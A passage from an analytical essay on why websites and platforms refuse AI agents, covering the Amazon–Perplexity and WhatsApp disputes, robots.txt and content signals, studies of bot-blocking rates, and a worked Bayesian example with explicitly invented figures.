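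Perplexity similarly argued in its appeal that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). It also answered Amazon's legal claim by arguing that only Comet's users, not Perplexity, had gained access to Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law requires a loss of at least $5,000. Amazon's evidence of loss included the many hours its employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet, which is the cost of keeping an agent out rather than damage the agent did.

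In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, after indicating that the decision was a close call. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from using Amazon accounts to do so. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case.

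On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, wrote for the three judges that the law punishes a person who gains access to a computer without permission, and that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person. The browser on the user's machine requests pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with that machine, so the person gaining access is the user. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals if they had helped Perplexity gain access.

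This reasoning may not protect browser agents that run in browsers on their makers' own servers, because those servers contact the shop directly.

### How the court weighed Amazon's reasons

When the court turned to whether Amazon would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, it examined the reasons Amazon had given. On shopping quality, Amazon had submitted declarations that the assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations", but Smith called this evidence weak. In an earlier case, customs officers had detained goods that a company had already promised to new customers, so the damage to its reputation was obvious. The harm to Amazon was more abstract, and it was unclear whether customers who had chosen to use the assistant would blame Amazon or the assistant for a poor purchase.

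People can also disagree about what counts as degraded. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages and show people products without taking their history into account. That would be worse for a customer who relies on Amazon to remember which printer they own, but a customer who wants the cheapest kettle might consider it an improvement.

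Amazon's security evidence was also weak. Amazon cited researchers who had found risks in Comet, but Perplexity said that it had since dealt with those risks and that Amazon's own expert had not fully reproduced them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. Smith accepted that the declaration gave "some support" to the idea that the assistant might make Amazon less secure, but found that support limited and partly answered.

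The ruling undermines the idea that Amazon's stated harms were so obvious that nobody need look for another motive. But Amazon's weak evidence of harm is not evidence that its stated reasons were a pretext. The judges were deciding whether to stop Perplexity before a trial, where Amazon may produce better evidence. They did not decide whether Amazon wanted to shut out a competitor, and their opinion mentions Amazon's own AI agents in only one sentence.

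### What the ruling left open

Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws and to the facts before the court. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as the trespass eBay alleged against Bidder's Edge. In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

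McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but doubts that Perplexity is safe yet. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against its own customers. He accepts that operators need to be able to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but expects that they "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have".

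Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin says relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

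Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. It objected in particular that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. That may address the worry that Muse's model could leak a password, but it does not address the objection that Meta stores passwords.

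### WhatsApp and its rival assistants

Meta was on the other side of a similar dispute over WhatsApp, its messaging service. The dispute concerned the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp. People added a chatbot such as ChatGPT as a contact and sent it messages, so no agent visited a website. The case is still useful because two competition authorities examined a rule that kept out rival AI products and that Meta had defended on technical grounds.

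| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Meta stops charging chatbots for replies to users |
| March 2025 | Meta adds its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe |
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans rival assistants, with three months' grace for those already there |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy's competition authority announces an order to suspend the ban |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
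| 9 June 2026 | The European Commission orders free access |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals |

The ban covered companies whose main product on WhatsApp was AI, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. Meta defended the ban by arguing that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

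AGCM (2025), Italy's competition authority, described a history that fits poorly with that defence. Meta had encouraged developers to bring chatbots to WhatsApp since 2022 and had charged for them. The company behind Luzia, a Spanish assistant, told the authority that its monthly payments rose from about $5,000 to over $1,000,000 in little more than a year. Meta then chose to abolish the charge. When Meta announced the ban, OpenAI offered to contribute to the cost of the infrastructure, and Luzia's maker asked Meta to exempt some kinds of message. Neither succeeded.

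The authority also said the ban could do lasting damage, because the first assistant to reach people may keep them. Meta's chief executive had told investors that he doubted people would use several assistants for the same kind of activity. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 listed countering Meta's advantage in distribution as one purpose of putting ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

AGCM's *A576* (2025), which announced the order, states that the ban appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position and might cause irreparable harm while the investigation continued. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* explains that the EU's highest court, in a case about Google's Android Auto, had distinguished platforms a firm builds for its own use from those it builds for others to use, and the WhatsApp interface was clearly built for others.

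The Commission concluded that Meta's March 2026 fee was in practice equivalent to the ban, although charging heavy users for what they used might have been a sensible answer to strain. It reached this view provisionally in April, when it also extended its own case to Italy (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026). Its order of 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

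Neither authority's announcement mentions strain on WhatsApp. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) comes closest to addressing it. The Commission's competition chief said that Meta "gave no convincing justification for its policy changes" and that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She added that the order required nothing technically burdensome, only a return to what Meta had been doing until January. The Commission evidently did not expect free access, which may last until June 2029, to overload WhatsApp.

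These findings are provisional and concern whether Meta appears "at first sight" to have broken the law. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta called the order regulatory overreach that lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free. That objection has some force against OpenAI but much less against Luzia. Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta, confirms that Meta appealed in August. Steptoe notes that EU judges suspended a similar order within a few months in 2001. It adds that in the main case the Commission will have to show whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive.

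### LinkedIn and Ryanair

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told it to stop, later citing its members' privacy. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2019 and again in 2022. The court doubted the privacy argument, partly because LinkedIn's own Recruiter product alerted recruiters when people they followed changed their profiles. As McSherry and colleagues explain, the 2022 ruling also held that a public web page has no gate, so nobody can break into it under the hacking law.

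hiQ lost in the end. In November 2022 the district court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on copying LinkedIn's data. An operator that fails under hacking law may therefore still succeed under contract law, which is the route Amazon is now trying. The outcome depended on what hiQ had agreed to. It did not establish that LinkedIn's concern for privacy was sincere.

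In December 2025 the Italian competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for abusing a dominant position in its dealings with travel agencies, which need access to its flights to sell them alongside other airlines' flights. According to the authority, Ryanair made passengers who booked through agencies go through facial recognition, then blocked agencies' bookings on its website. Later it offered agencies agreements that limited how they could combine its flights with other services. Ryanair said it was protecting passengers from overcharging and false contact details, and that it would appeal.

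Checking a passenger's identity could plausibly serve that purpose, but it is much harder to see how passengers benefit from a limit on combining Ryanair flights with other airlines' flights.

### Testing for a pretext

Few operators will admit that they refuse agents in order to keep out a competitor, so an outsider has to compare the rule with the reason given for it. Four questions help with this comparison, though the answer to each can be misleading.

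One test for a pretext is whether the rule exempts the operator's own agent. Amazon's shop admits Alexa for Shopping, and WhatsApp kept Meta AI. But almost any operator would do the same for honest reasons, because it can inspect its own agent, limit its traffic and fix it when it goes wrong. The exemption is stronger evidence of a pretext when the operator's own product does what the operator calls harmful, as LinkedIn's Recruiter arguably did. The test can also miss a pretext. The fourth booking site in the example has no agent of its own to exempt, but its refusal still protects its price.

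A rule may also reach further than the harm it is supposed to prevent. Fear of stolen passwords would explain why Amazon keeps agents out of customers' accounts, but hardly why it turns away ChatGPT-User, which mostly reads public product pages. WhatsApp's ban was mismatched in a different way, because it depended on a company's main product and not on how many messages the company sent. Yet operators often choose broad rules because such rules are easy to write and hard to get around. Meta could also argue that people chat with a general assistant far longer than with a restaurant, so a company's main product is a fair guide to the load it causes.

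A ban is harder to justify if a narrower rule would do. Meta could have limited the number of messages or accepted OpenAI's offer to share the costs, and its apparent failure to explore either option counts against it. But outsiders easily underestimate the work of writing a narrower rule, enforcing it and dealing with those who evade it, and a small shop may have nobody to do that work. A narrow rule can also be a pretext. The March fee looked much milder than a ban, but the Commission found that it had the same effect.

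The remaining test is whether the operator introduced the rule at about the same time as a competing product of its own. Meta banned other assistants seven months after it brought Meta AI to WhatsApp in Europe. But nearly every large company has launched an AI product in the past few years, and the traffic and security problems that operators complain of arose in the same period. Almost any rule against agents will therefore date from about the same time as one of the operator's products. Timing can also be evidence against an anticompetitive motive. Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop in about late 2024, before Amazon launched the shopping agents mentioned in the Ninth Circuit's opinion, although a company may well exclude competitors while it is still developing its own product.

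A company's reason can also be sincere even if it serves the company's commercial interest. Amazon may worry about stored passwords and also prefer that its customers use Alexa. Evidence of the commercial motive does not show that the worry is insincere.

### What an agent can do about it

An agent that compares prices will sometimes lose the operator a sale, but it can avoid giving the operator better reasons to object. It can read only the prices its user needs, and its maker can promise not to build a competing catalogue from them. The maker can also agree with the operator on who handles returns when the agent orders the wrong thing.

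An agent that identifies itself may be refused access, as Perplexity must have known, but by disguising its agent Perplexity gave Amazon a complaint that had nothing to do with competition. Secrecy is a real fault in an agent, whatever else a shop hopes to gain by refusing it.

The agent can also tell the traveller that the fourth site's price is missing. If the traveller then checks that site by hand, they can still compare all four prices, and the site has gained nothing by keeping the agent out.

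## What the form of a refusal shows about its reason

An agent that meets a refusal can look for evidence of the reason in the site's robots.txt file, its terms of service and the refusal itself. The agent can read all of these without sending trial requests, which the site's staff could mistake for an attack.

### Signals and the interests behind them

The table rates how strongly each signal points to each of the five interests. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. A dash means the signal provides little evidence of that interest.

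| Signal | Server load | Security and fraud | Other users | Advertising | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code 429 or 503 | Strong | Weak | – | – | – |
| Code 401 | – | Strong | – | – | – |
| Code 402, or a price | Weak | – | – | Some | Some |
| Code 403 without an explanation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rule for log-in and checkout pages only | Weak | Strong | Some | – | Weak |
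| Rule for pages with adverts only | – | – | – | Strong | – |
| Rule for the whole site | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rule for AI training crawlers only | Weak | – | – | Some | Some |
| Rule that singles out or exempts one company | – | Some | – | – | Some |
| Request to slow down | Strong | – | – | – | – |
| Content-use signals | – | – | – | Some | Some |
| Free API | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Exemption for the operator's own agent | – | Weak | – | – | Some |
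| Reason in the terms of service | If named | If named | If named | If named | If named |

### Status codes and the pages covered

Agents seldom receive the more informative status codes. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited thousands of popular websites under the names of AI crawlers and fetchers. Of the refusals, 82% were 403s and only 3.9% were 402s, which asked for payment. Another 7% were timeouts, in which the server never answered. These servers had answered an ordinary browser within the same minute or two, so an agent that took the timeout for a sign of overload would probably be wrong.

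A 403 response can include an explanation. In an example from MDN's *403 Forbidden*, the response includes a message that only an administrator may delete users. An agent should read any such text before guessing why it was refused, though the text may be a standard message from an intermediary.

The pages that a rule covers can be more revealing. TechSpot reported that eBay's robots.txt includes the line "Checkouts are strictly for human users", and CX Network reported that eBay closed its cart pages to all automated visitors except Google's shopping bot. People pay at checkout, so the most likely reason for such a rule is to prevent fraud, followed by protecting other buyers. Cart pages also take a lot of computing to serve, so server load is another possible reason.

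A rule that covers the whole site is much less informative about the operator's reason, because operators write such rules out of habit. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao studied the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2026). When a file named an AI visitor, it closed the whole site to that visitor 98.4% of the time, although the format allows rules for single folders. Marro and colleagues argue that operators have no standard way to state finer conditions, so they must either block all software or build a log-in system for it.

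### Names, exceptions and pace

A robots.txt file can name a crawler without refusing it. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked the websites of 569 startups. They found that 98 robots.txt files named GPTBot, but only 11 startups closed any of six common pages to it. On the wider web, according to Chowdhury, operators explicitly forbid GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, and they also explicitly allow it more often than any other.

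The bots a site chooses to name can still indicate its motive. Only five of the startups blocked any on-demand fetcher, whereas about 45% of the reputable news sites barred ChatGPT-User in May 2025. Both kinds of site have servers to protect, but a news site funded by advertising needs people to visit its pages themselves, and a startup usually doesn't. The difference suggests that many news sites were protecting income from their articles.

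A site that refuses an AI visitor by name may have given little thought to that particular visitor. Mehri and colleagues point out that the name may have come from a template. The three most restrictive news sites each barred 54 AI visitors, and they seem more likely to have copied a list than to have considered each visitor separately.

A rule against a single company can look like an attempt to exclude a rival when the operator is reacting to that company's conduct. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 26 sites that had given PerplexityBot partial access and then barred it completely in July 2024, a month after news came out that the crawler was ignoring robots.txt. Distrust explains that timing better than competition, although so many changes in one month may also mean that some of the sites share an owner or a template.

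Exemptions are ambiguous for a similar reason. eBay's user agreement forbids AI shopping agents that lack its permission. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that this covers Amazon's and Perplexity's agents but not ChatGPT, because eBay had worked with OpenAI on a trial of its Operator agent. Such an exemption could be meant to hold back competitors such as Amazon. It could also exist because a partner has agreed to conditions that an uninvited agent has not, and eBay knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

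A request to slow down is the clearest sign of concern about server load. Some robots.txt files contain a crawl-delay line, which tells visitors how many seconds to wait between requests. An operator worried about fraud or lost advertising would gain little from slower visits. A ten-second delay would add a minute and a half to a hotel search of ten requests, which the traveller would barely notice. But a one-hour delay would add nine hours, and an operator who asks for that is in effect refusing agents.

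### Content-use signals

Content-use signals state what a visitor may do with a page after loading it. Cloudflare (2025) introduced three of them for robots.txt in September 2025. The "search" signal covers search indexes, "ai-train" covers the training of models, and "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model, for instance to answer somebody's question. The "use" signal that Cloudflare is testing makes a fourth. A typical line looks like this:

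```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no, use=reference
```

Signals that permit some later uses of a page and forbid others are poor evidence of concern about load or fraud. Serving a page puts the same load on the server whether the visitor trains a model on it or discards it, and a thief with a stolen password does the same harm either way. An operator who distinguishes between later uses is more likely to care about lost readers or about rivals who reuse its work. Cloudflare mentioned the expense of serving crawlers, but also complained that companies use what they collect to compete with the people who made it.

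The traveller's agent should look mainly at "ai-input" and "use", since it isn't training a model. An operator who sets "use=immediate" lets visitors interact with the site but not store or reuse anything. That would suit a booking site that welcomes customers' agents but fears the agents' makers will build a rival catalogue.

The main difficulty is knowing who chose the values. By September 2025, customers had turned on Cloudflare's managed robots.txt for more than 3.8 million domains, and Cloudflare added "search=yes, ai-train=no" to all of them. It left out "ai-input" because it did not want to guess what those customers wanted. A value for "ai-input" is therefore better evidence of a deliberate choice. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found content signals at 21 of the 502 news publishers it tracks. Several have the same combination as Cloudflare's, but the Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet*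 also sets "ai-input=no", so somebody there probably thought about AI answers.

An agent can often see which lines of a robots.txt file Cloudflare wrote. The example in Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* has comments marking the beginning and end of the managed part, followed by the operator's own rules. A file without such comments may still come from another company's template. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, a draft for the IETF, that "no assumptions can be made about where a preference originates" unless the source is explicit.

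The working group's draft also leaves unclear how these signals apply to user-directed agents. Its "AI use" category excludes material that the user provides directly, but the group has not decided whether providing a link counts as providing the page. A rule against AI use therefore might or might not apply when the traveller pastes in the address of a hotel's website.

The content a site serves to agents can reveal its interest more plainly than a signal. Chen, Chen and Karray found that a major news publisher gave AI visitors a special page containing a bank's sponsored text. Browsers and visitors using the name Googlebot did not receive that page. The publisher evidently wanted advertising income from agents and sought it without turning them away.

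### Offers of access and stated reasons

An operator that offers a free API doesn't object to all automated access, but it probably wants to limit the load or know who is asking. An API with registered users lets it do both. A fee for the API suggests that the operator wants to replace lost income, but a fee can also keep a rival out, as Meta's fee for chatbots on WhatsApp did in the European Commission's view. The lack of an API is only weak evidence of the operator's reasons, because a small site may have nobody to build one.

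The conditions a site attaches to an offer of access may show more about its reasons than the offer itself. Bandara and colleagues propose a file, agents.txt, where a site would set separate terms for different kinds of visitor. Their example allows personal agents up to 100,000 tokens of text a day and requires training crawlers to have a licence. The daily limit suggests concern about load, and the licence requirement suggests concern about the value of the content. An agent would still have to infer both reasons, because the example states neither.

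One test for a pretext is whether the site exempts its operator's own agent, though such an exemption can also have innocent explanations. A visiting agent can usually learn from the site's public pages that the operator has its own agent.

The terms of service may give a reason, but it is often too general to help. eBay said its rules on agents were meant to protect buyers and sellers, apply usage limits and keep the service reliable. That explanation covers security, other users and server load at once, but leaves out advertising and competition, which operators have little incentive to mention.

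A rule's exact wording can be more useful than the explanation given for it. eBay's terms forbid, without permission, "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots", and any process that tries to place orders without human review. The mention of human review suggests that eBay worries about purchases nobody has checked. An agent that finds a camera and leaves the purchase to its user would avoid that harm, but the rest of the clause still forbids it to visit without permission.

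A new clause in a site's terms may restate an old rule. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new versions of eBay's terms side by side. The old version already barred automated access "for any purpose" without eBay's permission, so the new one, which took effect in February 2026, mostly added examples. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) observes that operators are turning to legal terms as agents become harder to detect. A recent change may therefore mean that an operator's technical defences have stopped working, rather than that it has a new reason to object.

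### One visitor under many names

Most refusals come with none of the clearer signals. Chen, Chen and Karray's study helps with these by showing what refusals across the web have in common. They started with the 10,000 most popular domains on a list from 18 October 2026, which yielded 4,705 distinct sites they could test. On each site, their software visited the home page and up to two pages linked from it. It requested each page 18 times, at least two seconds apart, with three requests as the Chrome browser and one under each of 15 other identities. The main test kept everything else the same, including the network address.

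The researchers counted a refusal only if Chrome received the page all three times. They counted a site as refusing a name if it refused that name on any of the pages.

| Declared name | Kind of visitor | Sites that refused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome, third visit | Browser | 0.2% |
| Firefox | Browser | 0.5% |
| An invented research bot | Unknown bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | On-demand fetcher | 17.7% |
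| Perplexity-User | On-demand fetcher | 20.3% |
| OAI-SearchBot | AI search crawler | 20.5% |
| ChatGPT-User | On-demand fetcher | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Search crawler | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | Training crawler | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | Training crawler | 27.8% |

When the researchers tried again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred. A briefly overloaded server would have recovered by then, but an operator may also keep a permanent rule to prevent overload.

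The Googlebot result is the most useful for finding the reason. Popular sites generally want Google to index them, yet they refused a visitor using Googlebot's name about as often as they refused ChatGPT-User. Sites could tell from the visitor's network address that it wasn't Google. Many sites apparently refuse any visitor that uses a well-known bot's name if they can't confirm who runs it. Sites refused the invented bot much less often, perhaps because its name didn't belong to a real bot.

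Two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, stood in front of 49% of the sites but enforced 75% of these refusals, about three times as many per site as elsewhere. Sites behind Akamai refused ChatGPT-User 45% of the time and the invented bot 32% of the time, so Akamai's filters seem to react to bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused them 27% and 0.9% of the time, respectively. Chen, Chen and Karray interpret this gap as the result of a rule written for AI names, although sites behind Cloudflare also refused the false Googlebot.

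Few sites singled out agents that work for one person. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one of the eight AI names, 726 refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers. When a site refuses an agent like the traveller's, whoever wrote the rule usually had other visitors in mind.

Sites usually didn't announce their refusals in robots.txt. In 88% of cases where a site refused a fetcher, the file did not bar that fetcher. Conversely, 62% of the sites that barred a fetcher in robots.txt served it anyway. The file is still useful evidence, since these figures imply that sites which barred a fetcher refused it 38% of the time, compared with roughly 19% for the others. News sites seem more consistent. In the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 47% of the news sites that blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names also barred both in robots.txt.

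### Differences by type of site

The kind of business offers a further clue. Chen, Chen and Karray used a language model to sort the sites by their home pages.

| Type of site | On-demand fetchers | Training crawlers | False Googlebot | Invented bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 36.9% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 18.1% |
| Online shops | 29.3% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 11.8% |
| Government | 26.3% | 30.6% | 33.7% | 11.5% |
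| Finance | 22.9% | 26.8% | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| News and media | 21.7% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| Software and documentation | 11.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 3.4% |

News sites refused training crawlers much more often than they refused the fake Googlebot, so some of them must object to AI companies specifically. Travel sites refused both equally often, which suggests a general filter against bots. An operator might buy such a filter to stop fraud or reduce load. Competition could also be a motive, because the same filter stops rivals that collect prices.

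*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of merchants, found a similar pattern. On 30 September 2026, two openly declared research visitors, a simple program and an automated browser, tried 555 sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 42.9% for travel and transport sites, though the sample was small (15 of 35), and 29.2% for retailers. It was 8.4% for lodging and hospitality, so the traveller's agent may do better on hotels' own websites than on travel sites.

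This survey also found operators sending contradictory signals. Twelve merchants published an llms.txt file, which is meant to help AI systems use a site, but neither visitor could open their home pages. Another contradiction appeared at 63 sites, which returned a 403 or 429 to the request for robots.txt itself and so withheld the rules they expected visitors to follow. Probably few of these operators had thought the combination through. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues identified a bot-protection service at 91 of the 119 sites that turned away at least one visitor, and a single service accounted for 61 of those 91.

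The researchers don't claim to know why any site refused. Every visitor they sent declared an identity, so without a comparison they couldn't rule out that a site was refusing all automated traffic, or everyone from their network in Ontario.

### What happened to a verified fetcher

Chen, Chen and Karray tested more directly whether proof of identity matters. They asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages where their own unverified Claude-User had been refused. The real fetcher sends the same name, but from a network address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages, including 90% of those behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and it declined to fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out.

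If those pages are typical, verification would cut Claude-User's refusal rate from 17.7% of sites to about 4%. Most of the remaining refusals would be pages that the fetcher itself skipped.

Many refusals therefore seem to come from an intermediary's default or its doubt about who is visiting, rather than an operator's considered decision to keep agents out. An agent that receives a 403 when it hasn't proven its identity has learned little about what the operator thinks of its user's task. Admission is also weak evidence of the operator's views, since letting verified fetchers in may be a default too. But an operator that pays Akamai to stop unverified software has made a real choice, even if it has never considered Claude or the people who use it.

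The study covers one week in October 2026, and its main figures come from a single university campus. Websites refused fewer requests from a home connection in the same country and from a data centre in Australia (16.0% and 11.9% for ChatGPT-User). These smaller tests covered only home pages, which may explain part of the difference. The only verified fetcher was Anthropic's, and it differed from the researchers' software in more than its address. The researchers avoided log-in, cart and search pages, so the study can't show how a booking site would treat a search for rooms.

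### The cost of honest identification

Some sites refuse an agent they would otherwise serve if it gives its real name without proof. In a further test on 1,028 sites, the researchers used a complete browser on the campus network and changed only its declared name. Of the sites that normally served the browser, 19.3% refused it when it called itself ChatGPT-User.

This burden is heavier for small operators. A large AI company can publish its network addresses and meet Cloudflare's conditions for a verified bot, which Lee and Becker describe as representing itself honestly and not abusing the access it gains. A volunteer who runs an open-source agent at home has no address range to publish. Signed requests could help because they don't require one.

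The chance of a refusal also grows with the number of sites an errand involves. If refusals were independent, an unverified agent that checked four travel sites would be refused at least once about 84% of the time, at the 36.9% rate for such sites. If proof of identity helped there as much as it helped Anthropic's fetcher, the figure would be about 30%.

Chen, Chen and Karray argue that verification should remove this problem, and they state that they are not advising agents to pose as browsers. A refusal can also lead to a wrong answer for the user if the agent treats the block page as the site's content. When the researchers had six language models answer questions from block pages, nearly all the answers differed materially from those based on the real pages.

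## Inferring the reason from mixed evidence

Most signals fit several reasons, so an agent has to combine them to infer why the fourth booking site refused it. It can start by asking what change in the visitor would make the rule pointless.

### What would make the rule pointless

People think about everyday rules in a similar way. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about an apartment with a no-shoes rule meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but leaves the floor clean, while a guest with dirty bare feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. People who judge such cases consider both the wording and the purpose.

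A rule's exceptions can sometimes reveal its purpose. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people about a summer camp that bans "cannonballing" into the pool. In some versions of the story, the splashes spoil children's art in a nearby tent; in others, the noise distracts the children. If the children are already making noise by popping paint balloons, a cannonball does little extra harm where the concern is noise, but it could still spoil the art. So a camp that relaxes the ban when the children are already noisy is probably worried about noise.

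The same question separates the five interests.

| Interest | Change that would make the rule pointless | Narrower rule that would then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server load | The visitor is slower | A rate limit |
| Security and fraud | The visitor proves who runs it, and the operator trusts them | Verified identity for logging in and paying |
| Other users | The visitor only reads | A ban on booking, buying and posting |
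| Advertising | The visitor pays, or brings a person to the page | A price per page |
| Competition | The visitor neither belongs to a rival nor leads customers to one | Terms against building a rival service |

The last column helps in judging a rule as well as explaining it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* borrows a legal test that requires a restriction to suit its aim, to be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and to do no more harm than good. If a slower visitor would do no harm, a rate limit would protect the servers as well as a ban does, so the ban fails the test because it is not the least restrictive option.

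A site that admits only verified agents might be protecting its accounts, its servers or its income, because a visitor with a verified identity is also easier to slow down and to bill. An agent can't observe how the operator would react to behavior it hasn't tried, so it has to look at how the site already treats other visitors.

### The hotel case in figures

Suppose the traveller's agent has found out three things about the fourth site. Its robots.txt admits search crawlers, the 403 came in answer to the agent's first request, and the company sells access to registered agents. Bayes' rule combines these findings:

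```
probability of a reason, given the findings
  = prior × likelihood of each finding under that reason
    ÷ the sum of the same product over all five reasons
```

The prior is the probability of a reason before the agent has any evidence. A likelihood is how often a site with that reason would show a given piece of evidence. All the priors and likelihoods below are invented.

| Reason | Prior | Admits search crawlers | Refuses the first request | Sells registered access | Product | Result |
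| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server load | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| Security and fraud | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0864 | 0.37 |
| Other users | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |
| Advertising | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0972 | 0.42 |
| Competition | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0324 | 0.14 |

A site funded by advertising nearly always wants search engines to send it readers, hence the likelihood of 0.9. A site short of capacity would more often refuse a visitor after several requests than at the first, so a refusal at the first request is unlikely (0.2). An operator trying to keep rivals out would seldom sell them access.

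Some findings help more than others. After the first, security, advertising and competition are equally likely, at 26% each. The second lowers the probability that server load is the reason from 18% to 5%, and the third lowers the probability for competition from 32% to 14%.

The agent can now infer that slowing down probably won't get it admitted. But advertising at 42% and security at 37% are close, and a remedy for one would not address the other. The agent could offer payment if the reason is advertising, or a signature if it is security. The ranking also depends on the priors. Starting with 0.35 for security and 0.15 for advertising would have produced 45% for security and 33% for advertising. Better priors would be hard to find, because studies that count refusals record what sites do, not why.

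### How the calculation can mislead

The table treats the five reasons as alternatives, although an operator may have several. Suppose 40% of the operators who mainly want to protect advertising also worry about fraud (again an invented figure). The chance that security is at least part of the reason then rises from 37% to 54%. An agent that assumed the most probable reason, advertising, and offered to pay would more likely than not overlook a security concern. The table also leaves out the possibility that nobody at the site chose the rule, which can happen when an intermediary sets it by default.

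Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the findings are independent once the reason is known, and here they may not be. One commercial filter could both admit known search crawlers and refuse AI agents at the first request, in which case the agent has counted the site's use of one filter as two pieces of evidence. If the agent leaves out the finding about the first request, security and advertising tie at 34%, and server load goes back up to 20%.

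An operator's stated reason is weak evidence of its real one, because operators with other motives can easily state a good reason too. Suppose 90% of operators who fear fraud mention security in their terms, and so do 80% of those who want to keep rivals out. If security was about 2.7 times as probable as competition before the agent read the terms, a mention of security makes it about 3 times as probable. The sale of registered access is better evidence for security, because it can let rivals in, although a high enough fee would still exclude them.

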